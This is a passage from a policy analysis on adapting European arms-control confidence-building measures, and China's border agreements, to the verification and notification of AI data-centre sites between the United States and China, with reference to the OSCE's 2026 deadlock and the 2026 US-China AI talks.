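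These ideas address the weakness that Zapad 2017 exposed, because an observer concerned with readiness would care less about which general commanded which brigade. But readiness is harder to verify than numbers. Two inspectors who count the tanks in a shed should get the same answer, yet they may disagree about whether the brigade could attack next week. "Reasonable sufficiency" would cause similar arguments at AI sites, which have no agreed standard of protection either.

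Sinirlioğlu did not expect significant new arms-control agreements soon and said that rebuilding could begin only after the war in Ukraine. Swiss Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis, who chaired the OSCE in 2026, wanted states to prepare in the meantime. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) quotes his warning that failing to prepare would be irresponsible. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was more concerned about the consensus rule. UATV reports that he accused Russia of abusing it.

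By September, OSCE members showed little sign of agreeing even on what to discuss. Russia's envoy to the organization, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that members had fundamentally different views of what caused Europe's security crisis. *West not Ready to Address Europe’s Security Crisis* (2026) reports that he therefore expected no discussion of it in the near future, but hoped for progress on the budget and the next chair.

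The need for consensus held up the OSCE's budget, but members eventually agreed. According to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026), they went five years without a regular budget and funded the organization with monthly stopgaps frozen at the 2021 level. They settled the 2026 budget in March, cutting more than a hundred posts, and the 2027 budget in November.

Ministers meeting in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December could not agree on a chair. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov did not attend. ABC Color (2026) lists six candidates: Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway. Russia routinely blocks NATO members, Turkey opposed Cyprus, and the European Union opposed Georgia. Switzerland proposed a package that would give Azerbaijan the chair in 2027 and others a turn later, but Russia did not fully support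 it.

The meeting ended without a decision. Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) reports that Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel warned there would be no Permanent Council, no decisions and no dialogue if members had not agreed by 31 December. He was pressing governments to compromise, so he had a reason to describe the worst case. Dave Elseroad of the Human Rights House Foundation told reporters that the organisation could continue because it had a budget, but would be weaker. Cyprus Mail's *Russia-Ukraine tensions flare as OSCE meets amid uncertainty* (2026) also reports that Canadian Foreign Minister Anita Anand suggested members pursue consensus rather than unanimity.

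A vacant chairmanship would directly affect the Vienna Document, because the Chairman-in-Office or a representative leads the first meeting about unusual activity. Some of the work might continue, since the forum that oversees the document has its own rotating chair, which France, Georgia and Britain were to hold in turn during 2026. But a dispute over who should run the organisation could still disable this procedure, which is meant to prevent war.

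### Causes that would recur at AI sites

Computing technology changes much faster than the tanks and howitzers in the Vienna Document. A declaration form based on today's chips could be misleading within a few years, even if every owner filled it in honestly. The Open Skies Treaty offers a partial remedy, because its parties approved new sensors through a technical commission without ratifying a new treaty. A similar body for AI sites could revise definitions and units of measurement, but it would still need the cooperation of any state that benefited from the old ones.

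The veto does most harm when the existing rule continues by default, because a state that likes an outdated threshold only has to refuse every change. A rule devised here for illustration would reverse the default by cutting the 5,000-square-metre threshold for buried halls by a fifth each year unless the parties agreed on another figure. The threshold would reach 2,560 square metres after three years. If the computing power that fits into a square metre grew by a quarter each year, the largest hall an owner could bury without notice would always hold about 50 megawatts. The state that preferred the old threshold would have to negotiate to keep it. If density grew more slowly, owners would have to send notices about trivial work and might persuade their government to leave the scheme.

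Zapad 2017 also shows that a threshold depends on who decides what counts as one activity. Running totals for buried halls would fail in the same way if a company could avoid them by changing the name on a lease. It would be safer to group halls by facts that can be checked in satellite images, for example by counting together all excavations within 10 kilometres of one another. This would sometimes combine the halls of unrelated companies, so their government would have to coordinate the notices.

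Quarrels outside the agreement may be harder to contain. Abkhazia has no military importance to most of Europe, but the dispute over its status helped stop nearly all Open Skies flights for a year. An AI agreement could state that giving notice or accepting a visit implies no view about who owns a territory, which might keep a border dispute from blocking a flight. It wouldn't stop a government from withholding cooperation to gain something elsewhere, as NATO governments did with the adapted CFE Treaty.

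The Vienna Document has no penalty for silence, which would be especially dangerous at AI sites, where a rival may have to decide whether to sabotage a site before it knows the truth. The more often innocent states stay silent, the less the rival can learn from silence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a site belongs to a breakout project, and 60% of breakout builders would ignore a question about their site. If only 10% of innocent owners ignored such questions, silence would raise the rival's estimate to 72%. If half of them did, the estimate would rise only to 34%.

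Russia had ignored Ukraine's questions about an earlier build-up in the spring of 2021, and no invasion followed that year, so its silence in 2022 was a weaker warning than silence from a state that had always answered. States with AI sites would need to answer routine questions in quiet years for a missing answer to mean much in a crisis. An agreement could encourage this by giving the asking state an extra inspection, outside the yearly quota, whenever a deadline passes without a reply. This would give an innocent state a good reason to answer on time, though a state planning a breakout might refuse the inspection too.

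## Applying the tools between the United States and China

China never joined any of the three European regimes. The Vienna Document's zone runs through Kazakhstan and ends at the Chinese border. The United States has more than thirty years of practice with these tools, while China has used only a smaller set of its own, mostly with its northern neighbours.

### China's border agreements

The Soviet Union and China began talks on the forces along their border in November 1989, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan jointly continued the talks with China. The five governments signed a confidence-building agreement in Shanghai in April 1996 and a force-reduction agreement in Moscow a year later. Both cover a strip 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border.

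The 1996 agreement, reprinted in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996* (1996), treats the four former Soviet states as a single "Joint Party", with China as the other party. By 15 December each year, each side tells the other how many troops and main weapons it will have in the strip on the following 1 January. The calendar matches the Vienna Document's, but most of the other rules are looser.

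| | Vienna Document | 1996 border agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the yearly data | All participating states | The two sides only |
| Notice of an exercise | 42 days, from 9,000 troops | 10 days, above 25,000 troops |
| Duty to invite observers | From 13,000 troops | From 35,000 troops |
| Answer to a worried question | 48 hours | 7 days, or 2 in an emergency |
| Visit after an unconvincing answer | If the host offers one | If the host offers one |

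Neither side may publish the figures or pass them to anyone else without the other's consent, even after the agreement ends. The agreement also caps exercises in the strip at 40,000 troops on the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border, and at 4,000 troops or 50 tanks elsewhere.

The 1997 agreement is closer to the CFE Treaty. According to zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, it limits each side to 130,400 troops from ground, air and air-defence forces, with a separate limit for border guards. Each side may keep 3,900 tanks in the strip. The areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, two large Russian cities near the border, appear to be exempt from inspection. Business Standard (1997) reported that the agreement included mutual inspections but did not affect strategic missiles, long-range aviation or the navy.

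China Daily's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017) reports that the two sides carried out more than 140 inspections and held more than 30 meetings in the first two decades. That is about seven inspections a year on a border of more than 7,600 kilometres. CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025) reports that the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said in June 2025 that all five states were fully implementing both agreements and that the year's inspections were on schedule. These accounts come from participants, who have an interest in presenting the agreements as a success. But the agreements have outlasted Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty, and Interfax (2026) reports that members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which grew out of the agreements, plan to draft a new one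 on military confidence-building.

China has therefore accepted foreign inspectors and yearly counts of its forces. It did so under equal ceilings and strict confidentiality, for forces on remote borders, and while relations with Moscow were improving. A similar confidence-building agreement with India, signed in 1996, was less successful. It limited exercises near the disputed frontier, but the two countries never agreed where the frontier ran. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. The United States and China are rivals in AI and over Taiwan, so the Indian case may be the better guide.

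### The 2014 memorandum

The American and Chinese defence ministries have a voluntary memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, which they announced in November 2014 during President Obama's visit to Beijing. Its first two annexes cover briefings on new defence policies and strategies, such as white papers, and observing each other's exercises. A third, added in 2015, covers using their defence telephone line in a crisis. Despite its title, the memorandum has no notification thresholds like those in the Vienna Document.

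The United States also wanted an annex on ballistic missile launches. The two sides had not agreed on one by September 2024, when China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China warned Washington beforehand, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. China has had a formal agreement with Russia on launch notices since 2009, so its reluctance has more to do with the United States than with giving notice.

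The ministries do not publish a log of the notices they exchange, so the memorandum's use is hard to judge. Their wider contacts have been fragile. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular talks resumed only after the two presidents met that November. Beijing has tended to cut off these contacts in protest when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want them.

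### The Chinese objection to transparency

Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side. A weaker state's forces survive partly because the stronger state can't be sure where they all are or how well they work. If both sides disclose the same facts, the stronger one can target those forces better, while the weaker one mostly confirms that it is outgunned. Beijing therefore puts more weight on declaring intentions than numbers. In 2020, when Washington wanted China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said China would happily take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

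The argument is weaker for the location of AI sites than for missiles, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is stronger for computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips and related technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese declaration of power capacity and planned halls would help Washington judge whether its chip controls were working and where to tighten them. Beijing could reasonably refuse to supply that information for a scheme meant to declare physical protection such as blast walls.

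One reply is that China has exchanged numbers with a stronger neighbour before. When the border talks began in 1989, the Soviet Union was much more powerful than China. But Moscow was not using the figures to restrict China's access to technology. An AI declaration could leave out power capacity and keep the entries on buried floor area and air defence, though the rival would find it harder to tell how much of the training cluster it could still strike.

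The way the parties set quotas also affects which side opens a larger share of its sites to inspection. Suppose the United States has 40 AI sites and China has 10 (both numbers are invented). If each country accepts three inspections a year at randomly chosen sites, each American site has a 7.5% chance of a visit and each Chinese site has a 30% chance, which is four times as high. Under the CFE Treaty's 15% rule, the United States would accept six inspections and China two, after rounding up, so the chances would be 15% and 20%. Using a percentage would address the complaint about quotas, but it wouldn't limit what inspectors might learn once inside.

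### The American objection to arms control

The usual American objection is that AI is unsuited to arms control. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. Governments could count tanks because civilians didn't need them. But the chips that train a military model can also run a bank's software, so limiting them would restrict the whole economy, and checking the limit would expose commercial secrets.

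President Trump adds that the United States should not give up its lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said Washington opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. (His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.) Bessent likewise described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

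Much of this is an objection to limits, which a CSBM would not impose. An American company would also be declaring things with far narrower uses than AI itself. A long-range air-defence battery, for example, has only one use.

The objection still has some force, because Beijing fears the work done inside the halls. If inspectors can confirm every wall and missile but cannot tell a commercial training run from a breakout, American officials may ask why they should admit inspectors at all. The best answer is that China may react to the walls anyway, and without an American explanation it would have to guess what they are for.

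### Private owners

European governments owned nearly all the tanks they declared. Most American AI sites belong to companies, so Washington would have to get the facts from them before passing anything to Beijing. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 has the same problem. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

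A duty to report incidents would not cover building work. To answer a question about a new trench within seven days, the government would also need someone at the company who knows what the trench is for and has permission to say so. Washington could make this a condition of something companies want, such as an export licence or help with security. Managed access could protect the companies' secrets during a visit, but they would still object if a declaration helped a Chinese competitor.

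Beijing probably has an easier task, since Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work and state-owned firms run many of the country's data centres. The same control makes its answers less convincing, because a Chinese company is unlikely to contradict its government in public. In the United States, local residents, journalists and permit offices can expose a false statement, as they did when xAI installed more gas turbines in Memphis than it had sought permission for. China therefore already gets a good deal of information about American sites without giving any in return. This weakens the claim that openness favours the stronger side, but it also gives Beijing less reason to disclose information about its own sites in exchange for more.

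### American-run sites in third countries

The European rules apply inside a fixed zone, which doesn't exist for AI sites. Some American-run sites are in the United Arab Emirates, where the strikes of March 2026 gave operators an ordinary reason to want air defence. If a long-range air-defence battery appeared beside one of these sites, China might want to ask about it. The Emirati government could say who owned the battery but might not know what AI models the Americans were training at the site.

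The Joint Party in the border agreements could be a model for handling this. For example, the United States and the countries that host American-run sites could form one side and China the other. The American side would send a single declaration and agree internally on who answers which question. The Emirates would have to consent, and might prefer not to appear in an American declaration to Beijing because they trade heavily with both countries. Russia and its three partners had an easier time because they had recently been one state with one army.

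Ownership can be more complicated than this. Suppose a local company in Malaysia owns a data centre with American chips, and a Chinese tenant trains models there. The site would be Malaysian under a rule based on the owner, American under one based on the chips, and Chinese under one based on the user. The rule based on the user comes closest to what a rival wants to know, but the tenant has the strongest reason to keep quiet, because declaring its use of the site would show Washington which supply to cut. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes an American rule of November 2026 that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese firms from gaining access to them through data centres there.

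Declaration by the host country avoids that difficulty but leaves out the user. The American rule also exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which may increase the share of computing in these countries that American firms run. If so, the problem of sites abroad is likely to grow.

### Secrecy for the leader and the follower

NATO and the Warsaw Pact were roughly matched when they negotiated, so each expected to learn about as much as it revealed. The United States is ahead of China in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

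A follower that sees how the leader builds its sites can copy what works and avoid expensive mistakes. The leader learns less in return. It may also need less reassurance, because it is less likely to suspect that its rival is about to break out. Suppose China puts the chance that an American site belongs to a breakout project at 30%, and the United States puts the chance for a Chinese site at 10%. If both sites pass the good check described earlier, China's estimate falls to 12.5% and the American one to about 3.6%. The exchange would take China's estimate below the 17% threshold for early sabotage in the heavy-hardening example, while the American estimate was already below it.

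On these invented numbers, Washington discloses more and learns little that would change its behaviour. It still benefits, because China might otherwise sabotage American sites. A leading state that believes it can protect its sites by other means may not value this benefit much, and one that intends a breakout will not want the check.

As the Chinese objection shows, the country that is behind also has secrets. China would like to hide how little computing power it has, or where a shortage hurts most, and the United States would like to hide how its best systems work. A declaration of physical protection reveals little about either, which makes it easier to negotiate than a declaration of chips or training runs.

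### The talks of 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a channel for AI incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

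On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

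The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Press reports do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. The Korea Times had suggested that the exchange promised by November would be the presidents' meeting itself.

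The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an outside observer can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

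Nothing published about these talks mentions the protection of AI sites. Data centres became an issue around the Shenzhen summit, but as places where Chinese companies could rent American chips. The incident channel, as experts describe it, would not obviously cover protection. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A buried data hall fits neither category, and neither would the bombing of a training cluster unless the attack used AI.

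### What could start without a treaty

The procedure for asking about unusual activity could start first. It needs no ratification, since the Vienna Document is only politically binding and the 2014 memorandum required only an agreement between two ministries. Both countries have also accepted such a procedure before, the United States under the Vienna Document and China in the 1996 agreement. Neither would have to declare anything until the other asked.

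For example, the two governments could add one type of message to the incident channel. A government that saw unexplained construction or new air defence at an AI site could send a question with a commercial satellite image attached. The other government would have seven days to reply, or two in an emergency, as on China's northern border, and both would keep the exchange confidential. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The border agreements' secrecy rule would help protect it, but would also keep others from seeing frivolous questions.

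China's habit of suspending contacts threatens the channel more than leaks do. If Beijing stopped answering during a quarrel over Taiwan, a nervous analyst in Washington might mistake its silence for evidence about a data centre. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to announce any suspension and by having civilian technical staff run the channel, since Beijing cut military contacts in 2022.

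The two governments could then voluntarily notify each other of new buried halls, using whichever parts of the notification rules both accept. A yearly list of sites would be harder, because China would want to know how Washington might use it in its chip controls. Regular overflights and inspections would need legal authority over airspace and private property, and probably a treaty. A single visit to a half-dug hall requires only an invitation and the owner's consent, so either government could offer one if a written answer did not convince the other.
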